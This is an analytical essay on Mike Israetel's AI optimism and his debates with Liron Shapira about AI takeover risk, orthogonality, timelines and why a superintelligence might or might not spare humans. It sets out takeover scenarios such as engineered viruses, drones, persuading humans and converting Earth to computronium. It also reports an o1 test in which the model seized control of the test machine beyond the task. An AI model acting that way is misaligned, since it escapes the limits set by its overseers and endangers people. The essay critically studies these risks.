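# Mike Israetel's optimism about superintelligence and his AI doom debates

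## Who Mike Israetel is and how he came to debate AI

Mike Israetel is a sports scientist and fitness entrepreneur who argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, will arrive within a few years and will almost certainly be good for humanity. He has made this case on several podcasts since 2025, most fully in two debates with Liron Shapira, a tech entrepreneur who hosts the show Doom Debates and puts the odds of AI ruining humanity's future at about even. The debates took place a year apart and total more than four hours, and the two men agree for long stretches. Both expect AI of godlike power by about 2040 and accept that it could kill everyone, but they disagree about whether it would.

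Israetel has a doctorate in sport physiology from East Tennessee State University and has taught at Lehman College, Temple University and the University of Central Missouri, according to the investor Joe Lonsdale in *Dr. Mike Israetel on Miracle Drugs, the Aesthetic Revolution, Living to 200*. He co-founded Renaissance Periodization (RP), a company that trains athletes and professionals, and he competes as a bodybuilder. He calls himself a "dilettante" in AI, according to the notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *I Desperately Want To Live In The Matrix* (2025), and he discusses it on a separate YouTube channel, Making Progress.

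His amateur status matters more for some of his arguments than for others. Much of what he says about superintelligence is reasoning about what a very intelligent agent would want, using economics, game theory and comparisons with animals. Anyone can try that, including a physiologist. But when he says that AI companies and security professionals will catch dangerous failures in time, he relies on other people's expertise, and he admitted in the second debate that he knows nothing about network security.

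He is also not an especially heavy user of AI. In Shapira's *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate* (2026), he said that his habits had hardly changed in a year because the models could not yet sort his email or run his schedule. He said his staff at RP had enthusiastically adopted Anthropic's Claude and were getting ten times as much done. A few minutes later he added that the company does not yet use much AI, because anything it tells customers has to meet a doctoral standard.

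### The appearances

Israetel says his interview on American Optimist, Lonsdale's podcast, was in 2025. Most of the 42-minute interview is about drugs, sleep and ageing. A little under eight minutes are about AI, specifically why it obsesses him and how people might misuse it. He also recalls forecasting in the interview that superintelligence could come as early as 2026.

Israetel's first debate with Shapira came out on 8 May 2025 and lasted two and a quarter hours. Shapira (2025) notes in *Mike Israetel vs. Liron Shapira* that Israetel had volunteered to debate him. The longest chapter, about 24 minutes, is about whether an AI would keep people around to study them, an idea that has remained central to Israetel's case.

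Some weeks later he spoke to Wes Roth and Dylan Curious, who host a YouTube show on AI news. The write-up in Dylan Curious Newsletter's *Dylan Curious & Wes Roth Podcast*, "Why ASI Will Outthink Humanity" (ASI means artificial superintelligence), is dated 30 June 2025, but Shapira dates the podcast itself to July. Israetel told them that ChatGPT is conscious every time someone starts it up. He still held this view in 2026, and explained that by consciousness he means self-awareness, which comes in degrees. He said a dog has some, a sober adult has more than a drunk one, and ChatGPT is somewhere on the same scale.

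On 24 December 2025, Machine Learning Street Talk released a conversation of nearly three hours that also included Jared Feather, a bodybuilder and exercise physiologist. Besides doom, it covers whether language models reason, whether a simulated mind is a real one, and what people would do once machines did the work. Sometime between the two debates, Israetel also discussed AI on the podcast of Bryan Johnson, the entrepreneur known for trying to reverse his own ageing.

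The second debate came out on 12 May 2026, according to the episode list in Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!*, and lasts a little over two hours. Shapira told viewers on 1 May that it had already been recorded, so the best current models Israetel refers to are those of that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos. By then their first debate had become the most popular episode of Doom Debates.

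### Shapira and loss of control

Shapira had been thinking about the subject for much longer. In 2007, when he was 20, he came across Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on the blog that later became the forum LessWrong. Yudkowsky did the most to popularise the argument that a superintelligence would by default destroy humanity. For years Shapira treated the danger as real but distant. He recalls in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!* that ChatGPT changed his view because it seemed to reason flexibly and grasp what words mean. He started Doom Debates in 2024. He describes the format as finding well-informed guests, asking why their P(doom) is not at least 50%, and trying to change their minds.

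P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. It is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to calculate it from. In the 2026 interview *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira puts his at 50% by 2050, though on another podcast he gave the date as 2040. By doom he means that humanity permanently loses more than 99% of the value its future could have held. He also offers a simpler test: whether the future will contain less of value than the present does. People could survive such an outcome.

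He thinks any two-digit figure is sane, including one guest's 12%, and he doesn't defend the 50% as a measurement. He calls estimates like 0.01% indefensible, and he picked a number far from them partly to show how overconfident he thinks they are. In the same interview he gave a 40% chance that an unstoppable AI will have caused the disaster by the early 2030s, which puts most of his risk in the next several years.

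Shapira considers loss of control the most likely outcome. He told Israetel that he expects clearly superhuman AI within a decade, perhaps sooner. A few years after that, he expects some AI system to have taken over a great many devices, or people to have handed them over. The system may obey someone for a while, but that control will then fail. At best, the system will answer to a small group and ignore everyone else, or look after people in a way they would never have chosen, as a zoo looks after animals. By the time people notice that they dislike the result, they will no longer be able to change it. Shapira thinks the outcome could easily be worse, with an AI that fills the world with paperclips or pursues some signal left over from its training that no human understands.

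All this assumes a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people in general, want. But Shapira does not think successful alignment would be enough. Defending his position against a series of challengers in June 2026, he divided it into three claims: godlike superintelligence is coming soon, the makers of the first superintelligences won't align them, and even with aligned superintelligence "the equilibrium is lethal". Israetel accepts the first claim, so he has to defeat both of the others.

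### The doom train

Shapira organizes such arguments with a metaphor he calls the doom train. The line ends at the conclusion that humanity is doomed, and each stop along the way is a reason to reject that conclusion. An early stop is the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, is a long way off. A later stop is the expectation that intelligence will bring good values with it. By the second debate, Shapira had catalogued 83 stops.

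Shapira sorts them into two groups of roughly equal size, according to whether they deny that AI *can* kill everyone or that it *will*. He has called this the core distinction in his argument, and it makes a conversation with Israetel much easier to follow, because Israetel tends to use several arguments at once.

Israetel and Shapira largely agree that AI could become able to destroy humanity. Israetel says that AI could not win a war against humanity today, because it runs in data centres that people can unplug. He expects its chances of winning to rise from low to even to near certain, with perhaps months or a few years between stages, until the contest resembles a man with a loaded pistol against a rabbit. When Shapira suggested that by 2040 people will look at AI as someone from biblical times would look at the present day, Israetel replied, "Absolutely." With little prompting, he added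 that an AI could wipe people out by the early or middle 2030s with an engineered virus or with tiny drones built in a hidden factory.

Israetel does not expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, because it would then have nobody to run the mines and factories that keep it going. This is a "will" argument, about what AI would choose to do rather than what it could do. He concedes that if it did want people dead, "we're not gonna stop it." Nearly all his other arguments are of the same kind. He thinks a superintelligence would gain more from studying people, trading with them and helping them flourish than from killing them, that it will start out with good values, and that other AIs would stop any that went wrong.

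Shapira and Israetel also disagree about whether people should keep control, though the debate never quite brings this out. Shapira's scenario is a loss of control, while Israetel is in favour of people giving it up. He expects a superintelligence to take charge of its own design, calls this "inevitable" and "preferred", and worries more about humans directing such a system than about the system directing itself. A world in which people have permanently handed the big decisions to a wiser machine might therefore count towards both Shapira's P(doom) and Israetel's idea of success, depending on how well people lived in it and whether they had truly agreed to it. At one point Israetel spoke of doom as the loss of a vast fraction of humanity, which is much narrower than the definition Shapira used in his other interview. This difference probably explains some of the gap between their numbers.

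### A string of zeros

In May 2025, Shapira described Israetel as a "low-P(doom) AI futurist". A year later he asked for Israetel's latest P(doom), and Israetel answered "Bunch of zeros repeating", with a one somewhere after them. Israetel granted that anyone can make up a story in which AI kills everybody, but he said such stories leave out the obstacles, and that the probability falls to practically nothing once they are included. Shapira thought everybody's estimate should be at least 1%, and later in the conversation he tried to get Israetel to 5%, but Israetel kept his estimate.

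Near the end Israetel explained where the zeros come from. He gets off the doom train at many stops, and at each one he gives himself perhaps a 1% chance of being wrong. For doom to happen he would have to be wrong at all of them, so he multiplies. Three such stops make one chance in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the stops are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the others more likely to fail. Israetel's stops are not independent, because several of them assume that a superintelligence will think clearly about its long-term interests and conclude that people are worth having around. If that assumption is false, the stops that depend on it fail together. Suppose the first stop still has a 1% chance of failing, but once it fails, each of the other two has a 50% chance of failing too. The combined probability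 is then 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in 400. That is still a low P(doom), but it is 2,500 times higher than the first answer, even though Israetel's confidence in his best argument has not changed. He offered the 1% only as an illustration, and both results depend on it.

Shapira found it odd that anyone would want so many stops at once. That seems a little unfair, since a person with several good reasons is entitled to use them all. But if the reasons depend on one another, the extra ones can't justify a probability with a long row of zeros.

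Israetel sometimes sounded less confident than his near-zero P(doom) would suggest. Asked whether a superintelligence would ever repurpose the planet at humanity's expense, he said he "wouldn't say never". He closed the second debate by thanking Shapira and saying that if superintelligence does spare people, those who raised the alarm will deserve much of the credit. That remark is consistent with a tiny P(doom) only if his estimate already accounts for their work, and so assumes that many people don't share his confidence.

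## How soon he expects superintelligence and what he thinks it will bring

In February 2026, Israetel posted on X that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would likely arrive in 2026 and almost certainly in 2027. He remembers giving Lonsdale a similar forecast the year before. When he returned to Doom Debates in spring 2026, he thought that earlier forecast was "looking pretty damn good."

Israetel's dates for ASI are less startling than they sound, because his definition, which Shapira read aloud in the second debate, sets a lower bar than the term suggests. An AI qualifies if it can do many important kinds of work that people now do on computers, at comparable or better quality and orders of magnitude faster. He had in mind fields like science, mathematics, engineering and biology. A very fast system could therefore qualify even if it couldn't do most kinds of computer work and was no better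 than a competent professional at those it could do. Israetel called this "narrow ASI".

He also wrote that such a system leads to invention, and to changes in industry and daily life, radically faster than today. He told Shapira that he defines superintelligence by its impact, which makes the forecast hard to score. Under that definition, ASI arrives only once the inventions do, but if the impact is just something he expects to follow, ASI could arrive before most people notice anything. Israetel used the word both ways, saying that GPT-5.5 was already superintelligent by the standards of 2021 and also that the world would start to feel ASI towards the end of 2026.

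A stricter definition makes arrival by 2027 much less likely. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction more precise and gave it about a 6% chance. But the same post rates transformatively powerful AI as more likely than not within ten years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. So someone can be nearly as excited about AI as Israetel is and still think 2027 is too early, if they use a stricter definition.

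Israetel has later dates for stronger systems too. Put together, his forecasts from the post and the second debate look like this:

| When | What he expects |
|---|---|
| 2026 or 2027 | ASI by his own definition |
| End of 2026 | A noticeable flood of AI discoveries, growing from then on |
| 2027 | AI finding drugs for longer life and rethinking the microprocessor |
| 2028 | AI that is superintelligent "by almost every measure", but only in data centres |
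| 2030 | Useful robots in factories and homes |
| 2031 to 2041 | AI that could keep itself going without human workers |
| 2040 | Many people living as software |

### Why physical power comes later

The long gap between 2028 and the 2030s comes from Israetel's view that "atoms are harder than bits". To do without people, an AI would need machines to mine lithium and tantalum, make chips, build robots and run the supply chains. He thinks this whole process is much closer to 0% automated than to 100%. Killer robots could win a war, he said, and then die out because none of them could reopen the mine that supplied their processors. He thinks the world is hundreds of millions or even billions of robots short. Making up that shortfall would take another five to ten years by his "psychotically optimistic" estimate, and maybe more like fifteen.

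Israetel's range depends on how fast robots can build more robots. In a podcast on AI in 2040, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI discuss what would happen with 100,000 self-improving robots. Starting from that number, twelve doublings would make about 400 million robots, and fourteen would make 1.6 billion. That would take 12 to 14 years if the number doubled every year, or six to seven years if it doubled every six months. Israetel's range is therefore reasonable, but nobody knows what the doubling time will be.

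Shapira didn't think robots mattered much. He said an AI already has a million bodies in the people it can pay online to do things. It could also persuade people, until millions or billions of them were in effect working for it. Israetel agreed that AI has those people, and admitted that if an AI had human followers who kept the mines and factories running, a disaster "could pop off sooner". But he still thought this was a bad plan for the AI, because a war among humans might destroy data centres and power grids just when the AI was at its weakest.

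Shapira has the stronger argument here. The estimate of five to fifteen years is for when AI could survive without human workers. Shapira mainly fears that people will lose control of the world, which could happen sooner, because an AI with money and persuasive skill could get its way while people still mined the lithium.

### The forecast against late 2026

The year Israetel called likely is almost over. His forecast looks best in mathematics. In the spring he pointed to GPT-5.5's proofs for old problems, including some posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Experts needed days or weeks to check these proofs, and Israetel predicted many more like them by the end of the year. He was right, as AI has since proved major open results.

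The case is weaker for ordinary professional work. Patel, who uses AI every day, thinks it is "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work. Israetel's definition requires only many kinds of computer work, so a system could meet it and still fail at plenty of others. But the changes he expects in industry and daily life would need AI that is useful well beyond mathematics.

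Mathematics may have moved faster because its results are much easier to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering) forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, half the time, some programming tasks that would take people years or even decades. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to verify and need little original thought. Mathematical proofs can need a lot of original thought, but a computer can check a formal proof line by line. An AI can therefore fail thousands of times and keep the attempt that works, whereas nobody has a program that can check a research report this way.

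Biology is slower because a promising drug, however quickly AI finds it, still has to go through several rounds of trials in people, which usually take years. Israetel's prediction for 2027 was about discovering drugs, so slow trials would not refute it. But a drug that AI discovers in 2027 will probably not reach patients until the 2030s, unless trials become much faster.

On a generous reading, the 2026 forecast came true for mathematics and some programming, but not yet for office work in general. The broad industrial revolution he expected with it hasn't happened yet either. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) explains that people still disagree about whether AGI is coming soon because the year's evidence hasn't settled the matter. "Almost certainly" looks too strong for 2027. The models are already fast enough, but if Patel is right, they still lack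 basic abilities to learn, and those may not improve at the same pace as speed.

### Bodies, understanding and learning

Israetel himself has noticed another weakness, which is that AI still understands the moving, three-dimensional world much less well than it understands text. He remarked on this after Shapira showed him the pull-ups he had spent a month improving with AI and his phone camera. Israetel told him to go substantially deeper. According to Calfkicker's *Dr. Mike Israetel Is In Love With AI, But Finds It Lacking*, he also told Men's Health that a person can picture a squat and work out which way the knees go, but AI mostly can't. The headline includes the charge that he finds fault with AI when it suits his business. He does sell training advice, but he also says he is waiting for AI with a body.

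In his long conversation on Machine Learning Street Talk, Israetel discussed whether intelligence needs a body and whether AI understands anything. The episode's reading list includes three well-known works by sceptics. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the AI research of his day to alchemy and argued that digital computers could not copy some of the ways people think. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The man seems fluent to people outside but understands nothing, and Searle argued that the same is true of a computer running a program. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything to a machine that can only relate them to other symbols, and answered that some of them must connect to things the machine can sense.

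Searle's argument matters little for a forecast because Israetel defines ASI by what a system can do, and a machine that proves a theorem without understanding it has still proved it. Harnad's argument is more relevant. A system whose words connect only loosely to the physical world should be worse at physical tasks, and Israetel sees this when AI analyzes a squat.

The Machine Learning Street Talk conversation also covered what the show calls the "live learning problem". Today's models do most of their learning before release. After that, what a model learns from a user generally lasts only while the text is in its context window, or in notes saved for later. A new employee, by contrast, keeps getting better at the job. Patel has argued for a year and a half that gaps in models' basic learning abilities make them less productive.

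Israetel told Shapira that ASI will learn continuously, stay aware of what it is doing and be "deeply wise". His February definition includes none of these traits. When he predicts ASI by 2027, he means a system that works very fast in several fields, but his case for its safety depends on it being wise and self-aware. The fast system could well arrive on his schedule without that self-awareness, and his reassurances would not yet apply to it.

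### Whether ChatGPT is conscious

Israetel defines consciousness as self-awareness, which comes in degrees, and he thinks ChatGPT is already somewhat conscious because it has some self-knowledge. It can explain accurately what it is and look back over what it has written in a conversation. He concedes that it has access only to its words and not the processing behind them, but says people are hardly better off, because their thoughts just "bubble up" too. He expects a superintelligence that watches a million webcams and follows every ChatGPT conversation at once to be far more conscious than any human.

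The obvious objection is that a system can describe itself without experiencing anything. *Exchange with ChatGPT on the “Easy” and “Hard” Problem of Cognitive Science* lists learning, speaking and planning among the capacities that a science of the mind has to explain. Researchers can observe these from outside, but they can't observe in the same way whether the system feels anything. Israetel's own account of how ChatGPT improved supports the objection. He said an early version had only a weak idea of what it was because its training text came from before language models were common, while GPT-5.5 has read a great deal about them. That explains how a model learns facts about language models, but a model could learn facts about any other subject in the same way.

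His human examples don't quite fit either. He said a person in a rage is less conscious than one who notices the anger and lets it pass. The person in a rage has less self-control and perhaps less insight, but that doesn't mean they feel less. A baby with no self-awareness can still be in pain. If experience and self-awareness can vary separately in people, a machine could have a lot of one and none of the other.

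Shapira said he was confused about where to draw the line, which seems sensible. Others have made up their minds. The hosts of the podcast Conspicuous Cognition discuss how the biologist Richard Dawkins gave Claude a novel he was writing and was so impressed by its comments that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are." One of the hosts, the philosopher Henry Shevlin, predicts that so many people will come to treat AI as conscious, overwhelmingly because of how it talks, that the debate will be reshaped. That could happen whether or not AI feels anything.

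### The future he hopes for

The question matters because, in Israetel's picture of the future, most people end up as software. As he tells it, the new superintelligence finds that primates who feud and fight wars are running it. It still needs them to build its data centres, so it uses genetic engineering and machine parts to make them healthier, cleverer, calmer and more peaceful. He often discusses the medical side in interviews. He talked with the physician Peter Attia about whether AI could reverse ageing, and told Lonsdale to expect an "aesthetic revolution" from the 2030s.

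Next, he expects people to move into computers, perhaps keeping a robot body for the physical world. He thinks the advantages will be so great that most people will give up their biological bodies, and that those who do will be immortal. Meanwhile, he expects the AI to start improving people's values. He thinks its makers will have given it some of the best human values, and that it will find better ones and teach them to people, along with better answers about why people are here.

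He is less sure what will happen to the Earth. The AI might improve the planet and leave parts of it alone to see what shrimp evolve into. Or it might record people and every other organism that contains useful information, then turn the planet into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. Israetel said that if he were the ASI, he would probably choose computronium, because it would give him the best chance of surviving for trillions of years.

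Many people would not consider that a good outcome. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Émile Torres (2026) argues against visions in which digital beings replace humanity, and cites a post by Elon Musk that calls spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The AI critic Gary Marcus found the post terrifying. The economist Robin Hanson takes the opposite view, and suggests in Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that we think of AI as humanity's descendants. Israetel hopes for something gentler than replacement, since he wants people alive today to make the transition themselves.

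But people might not survive being upgraded or uploaded. The economist Tyler Cowen begins a talk on life after AGI with the old puzzle of a ship whose planks are replaced until none of the originals is left. Gradual upgrades to a person raise the same puzzle. Scanning is harder to defend as survival, because if a computer copies someone's mind and the person survives the scan, the copy may live for ever but the original will still die. And if self-description is not enough for consciousness, uploaded people could report happy lives without experiencing anything, and talking to them would not reveal this.

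Even if the uploads are conscious, their saying later that they are content won't show that the change was good, because the AI will have reshaped the values they judge it by. People would have to agree to the change while they still held their own values. Israetel said that most people would choose to leave their bodies, but that he could not speak for everyone. He imagined uploaded humanity cheerfully letting the AI scrap the planet, but he did not say what would happen to anyone still living on it.

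## Whether a superintelligence would choose to spare people

The future Israetel expects depends on a superintelligence letting people live. He expects AI companies to give it good values, but he thinks people would be safe even if the companies failed. In the second debate, he asked Shapira to imagine a completely Machiavellian AI that controls its own design and cares only about surviving for as long as possible. He said even this AI would keep people around and help them flourish, out of "pure rational self-interest". Shapira called this a safety net, and Israetel agreed.

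### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

The usual example of a superintelligence that would not spare people is one that only wants to make paperclips and turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips or the machines that make them. Israetel thinks this is absurd. He said that today's ChatGPT will call the plan ridiculous if asked, and that a far wiser system would see that its own plan was ridiculous too. It would then drop the goal, since it controls its own design. He argued that a system unable to do this would have less control over its mind than humans have over theirs, and that people could exploit this weakness to hack it and turn it off.

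Shapira suggested that a cockroach with an intelligent brain might just want infinite cockroaches. Israetel replied that people are all cockroaches deep down, but have learned to overrule their instincts. A thirsty man in an airport customs line doesn't run past the guards to reach a drinking fountain. Some Buddhist monks have enough self-control to set themselves on fire and sit still.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains why intelligence might not have this effect on an AI's goals. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. That skill can serve any end, so he proposes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (a goal pursued for its own sake). On this view, an AI could be brilliant and want nothing except to count the grains of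 sand on a beach.

Suppose the paperclip AI considers rewriting itself to give itself a more sensible goal. The only standard it has for judging the rewrite is its present goal. It predicts that it would make fewer paperclips afterward, so it decides against the rewrite. Greater intelligence only makes that prediction more accurate. The AI might understand why people find its goal absurd, and explain why better than they could, and still have no reason to stop.

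Israetel's own examples fit this account. The man in the customs line ignores his thirst because he wants to stay alive and drink later. The monk presumably lets himself burn for something he values more than his life. Both overrule one desire for the sake of another. A paperclip AI could show the same self-control by hiding its plans for ten years.

People do sometimes change their final goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't much like children but decides to have one, expecting to come to love it. He thinks an AI might change its goals too, for instance if others could inspect them and would only make deals with an agent that truly valued keeping its word. It might also already want to become more compassionate. But in these cases the AI has a reason to change because of something it already wants.

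Another of Shapira's guests, who goes by Lumpenspace, ruled out the paperclip outcome because it is boring. This seems to conflict with his claim that nobody can predict how a superintelligence thinks, since he would have to know what it finds boring.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't show that a paperclip AI is likely, though. *Bostrom on superintelligence* (2014) draws attention to the words "could be" in Bostrom's claim that an AI could be programmed with stable and overwhelming final goals. Whether a company would produce such an AI by training a language model is a separate question. Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018) tests the framework against several objections, including the messiness of human motivation. An AI that learned from human writing might likewise have many conflicting goals. It might resolve the conflicts by reflection,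 as Israetel expects, and it would probably not settle on making paperclips. But Shapira pointed out that a mixture of goals still works like one complicated goal, and that neither he nor Israetel knows what it would contain.

Israetel says the AI will pursue its long-term self-interest instead of making paperclips, but wanting to exist for billions of years is also a final goal, and intelligence alone doesn't produce it. A self-interested AI and a paperclip AI might also behave much alike. Bostrom argues that almost any ambitious agent will want to survive, become smarter and acquire resources, because these things help with almost any goal. A paperclip AI, for example, has to survive to make paperclips. So even if Israetel is right about paperclips, he still has to show that an AI with these needs would do better with people than without them.

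### Earth as something to study

Israetel thinks a superintelligence would spare people mainly because they are worth studying. Shapira recalled saying in the first debate that an AI bent on spreading through the galaxy would turn Earth into a factory for space probes, and would run it at 300 degrees Celsius if that worked best, killing everyone. Israetel answered that the AI would destroy its best source of learning, because nothing else in the solar system is as complex as Earth and human society.

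In the second debate he added that improving a complex system takes more knowledge than keeping it stable or letting it fail. A doctor needs no knowledge to let a patient with a gunshot wound die, but needs a good deal to keep the patient stable. By this reasoning, an AI that learned to make ecosystems and people flourish would understand reality better than one that wiped them out.

He thinks the AI would badly want that understanding. It would have learned about the world from human data, which contains mistakes and gaps, so it would want to check things for itself. It might also meet aliens one day, and since it wouldn't know whether they were friendly, it would want to be as intelligent as possible before they arrived.

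Bostrom agrees with part of this. He thinks an AI with very large ambitions and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would put an enormous value on improving its mind. But the formal value of information is usually how much better an agent can expect to do with it than without it. Information that will never change a decision is worth nothing, unless the agent values knowledge for its own sake. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

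While an AI still had to deal with people, it could learn a lot from them that would affect its decisions. It's less clear what they could teach it about harvesting energy from a distant star. Studying human wars might help it a little against aliens, but it could learn about those wars from thousands of years of records, and it could invent and simulate opponents much less like us.

Shapira compared Earth to a hard drive that happens to have something on it already. An AI could use the same matter for anything else, so to spare people it would have to prefer the present contents to every alternative. Israetel replied that Earth is unique. That is a good reason for caution, since a careful agent would check whether it might need something before erasing the only copy, especially with so many lifeless planets to use first.

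But the AI could make another copy, and Israetel's own picture of the future includes one. He conceded that once the AI had studied people fully, it might rebuild Earth for some other purpose. His argument therefore implies that the AI would spare people for an unknown length of time. It could be a long time, because observing five generations of real people takes five generations. It could also be short, if the AI can learn the same things from a simulation that runs a million times faster.

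The AI might also treat its subjects badly. Human researchers study cancer by giving it to mice. An AI that wanted to know how societies collapse might learn most by making some collapse, and it might not need eight billion people for the experiment. Israetel would say that it learns more by helping people flourish, but a selfish AI would choose what counts as an improvement. Farmers have improved chickens by their own standards by breeding them to grow faster, and this has been bad for the chickens.

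### Trade

Israetel also thinks that an AI would profit from trading with people, even when it can do everything better than they can. He relies on comparative advantage, the principle that the economist David Ricardo used to explain why a country can gain from trade with one that is worse at making everything. What matters is how much of one thing each side gives up to make another. Suppose an AI and a person can each spend an hour making computer chips or writing reports:

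| | Chips in an hour | Reports in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 100 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The AI is better at both making chips and writing reports. But it gives up one chip for each report it writes, while the person gives up only half a chip. So the AI and the person can both gain if the AI trades the person between half a chip and one chip for each report.

Say the AI buys two reports from a person for 1.5 chips. Writing them itself would take the time it needs to make two chips, so it gains 0.5 chips. The person earns 1.5 chips in an hour instead of making one, and also gains 0.5 chips. Israetel is right that these gains don't disappear just because the AI is far more productive.

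However, the person needs food, land and energy. If the AI could use those resources to make five extra chips an hour, it would be 4.5 chips an hour better off without the person, even after losing the 0.5 chips it gained from trade. This gap grows as the AI improves. If the AI becomes ten times better at both jobs and at using resources, the resources will yield 50 chips an hour, but the same trade will still save it only 0.5 chips an hour.

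Shapira illustrated this point with an island of people who are bad at making everything. Ricardo's law shows that it's better to trade with them than to ignore them, he said, but it assumes that nobody can take the island and build a factory there. Yudkowsky makes the same objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. Comparative advantage did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, he argues, because a horse's work was no longer always worth the cost of its hay. He also points out that Europeans could often gain more from Native Americans' land than from trading with them.

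Israetel replied that taking the island would require resources that the AI could have used for something else. That is true, and the example should include it. But the AI would use those resources only once and would keep benefiting afterward. If removing the person takes 450 chips and the AI then gains 4.5 chips an hour, it will recover them in 100 hours, or about four days. That delay is negligible for an agent that plans billions of years ahead.

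Israetel then conceded that the value of what people produce for the AI will shrink to "very tiny" by 2040. Shapira said that if the AI wasn't going to trade with people by then, there was little left to argue about, and Israetel cheerfully agreed. Trade gives an AI a good reason to keep people alive while it needs them in its mines and factories, but by Israetel's own timetable, that need could end in the 2030s.

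### The cost of war and the size of space

Israetel also thinks war is almost never a good idea except in self-defence, which he sees as another reason an AI would not bother to take Earth. He said he doesn't depend on anyone in China but would much rather buy cheap Chinese goods than conquer the country and build his own factories there. He thinks Hitler could have made Germany enormously powerful through trade.

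Countries that go to war lose lives and money largely because the other side fights back. Israetel doesn't expect people to resist a mature superintelligence very effectively. If an AI can win with so few losses, the history of human wars is a poor guide to what it would decide.

He also suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that the AI might leave Earth. Space contains vastly more energy than Earth, and he asked why an AI would waste anything on killing people when it could collect the energy of a star. He compared people to a coyote in the desert, which nobody would go out of their way to kill. Shapira answered that if an AI had to spend 0.1% of its resources to clear people off the planet, it would, because it would then have the planet.

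That answer is convincing for an AI that still has most of its factories on Earth, but less so for one that has already spread through the solar system. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that already had the rest would need more than two million years to recover 0.1% of the Sun's yearly output from Earth's share. Israetel's AI hopes to live for trillions of years, so taking Earth's sunlight might still be worthwhile, but it would hardly be urgent.

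An AI could end life on Earth without fighting anyone. Yudkowsky imagines it surrounding the Sun with collectors that capture all the useful light. To keep Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap and give up a little energy. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault wouldn't hand it over just because it was a small part of his wealth. People also destroy coyotes' habitat when they build houses, though they have nothing against coyotes.

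An AI satisfied with a modest amount of energy would leave plenty for everyone. Yudkowsky doubts that companies will build such an AI, because they train their systems to keep going when problems are hard. In one hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a way to control the machine running the test, and started a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the secret text the model was looking for.

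Israetel can't easily assume that a superintelligence would have modest goals, because the one he describes wants to conquer galaxies. Bostrom argues that even an AI that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, to build stronger defences and work out better ways of running the planet.

Earth's small share of the sunlight does help Israetel's case if the AI has some other reason to keep people. Yudkowsky's argument is about superintelligences that don't care about people, and he accepts that Arnault might spend $77 on something he wanted. If studying Earth remained even slightly useful, that could justify losing half a billionth of the sunlight. The two arguments are stronger together than either is alone, but the AI would have this reason to spare people only if it were still learning from them by the time sunlight became its main concern.

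Leaving people alone could also be dangerous for the AI. Israetel says the AI would be too powerful to see people as pests, and that people would never turn against something a thousand times more useful than an iPhone. But people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and the new one might be a serious rival. The AI could prevent this by watching people closely and limiting what they could do. That would be better for it than losing a war, but people probably wouldn't flourish under those conditions.

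### Morality as game theory

Israetel's last argument is that a more intelligent AI would be more moral. He thinks moral feelings evolved because they helped people deal successfully with one another, so "altruism is just game theory". A dog won't bite someone it knows, but it might bite a stranger who startles it, because it can't think about the wider consequences. People can, so they are more moral than dogs. A superintelligence would understand those consequences far better than people do, so he expects its morality to exceed ours by as much as ours exceeds a dog's.

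Game theory explains why selfish agents often cooperate. Suppose two of them deal with each other repeatedly, and each gets 3 points a round if both cooperate. If one cheats while the other cooperates, the cheater gets 5 points, but the victim then refuses to cooperate again and the cheater gets only 1 point in every later round. If *p* is the chance of another round after each one, cooperating is worth 3/(1 − *p*) points on average and cheating is worth 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperating does at least as well whenever *p* is 0.5 or more, so a selfish agent that expects a long relationship should cooperate.

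But this depends on the victim being able to punish the cheat. If the stronger agent can take 5 points in every round and the weaker one can do nothing about it, cheating is always better, however long the relationship lasts. Understanding game theory more deeply therefore won't persuade the stronger agent to cooperate.

Shapira objected that human morality developed under conditions that a superintelligence would escape. Each person has one body, has to sleep and depends on others for almost everything. Someone caught cheating will have trouble finding friends or partners, which Shapira thinks is why psychopaths have remained a minority. A superintelligence could run everywhere at once without sleeping and take what it needed by force.

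Israetel mentioned Stalin, who killed his rivals for decades without anyone killing him in his sleep, and acknowledged that this example supported Shapira's side. Shapira noted that Stalin still depended on other people. But Stalin needed any one person's goodwill much less than ordinary people do, and this did not make him more moral.

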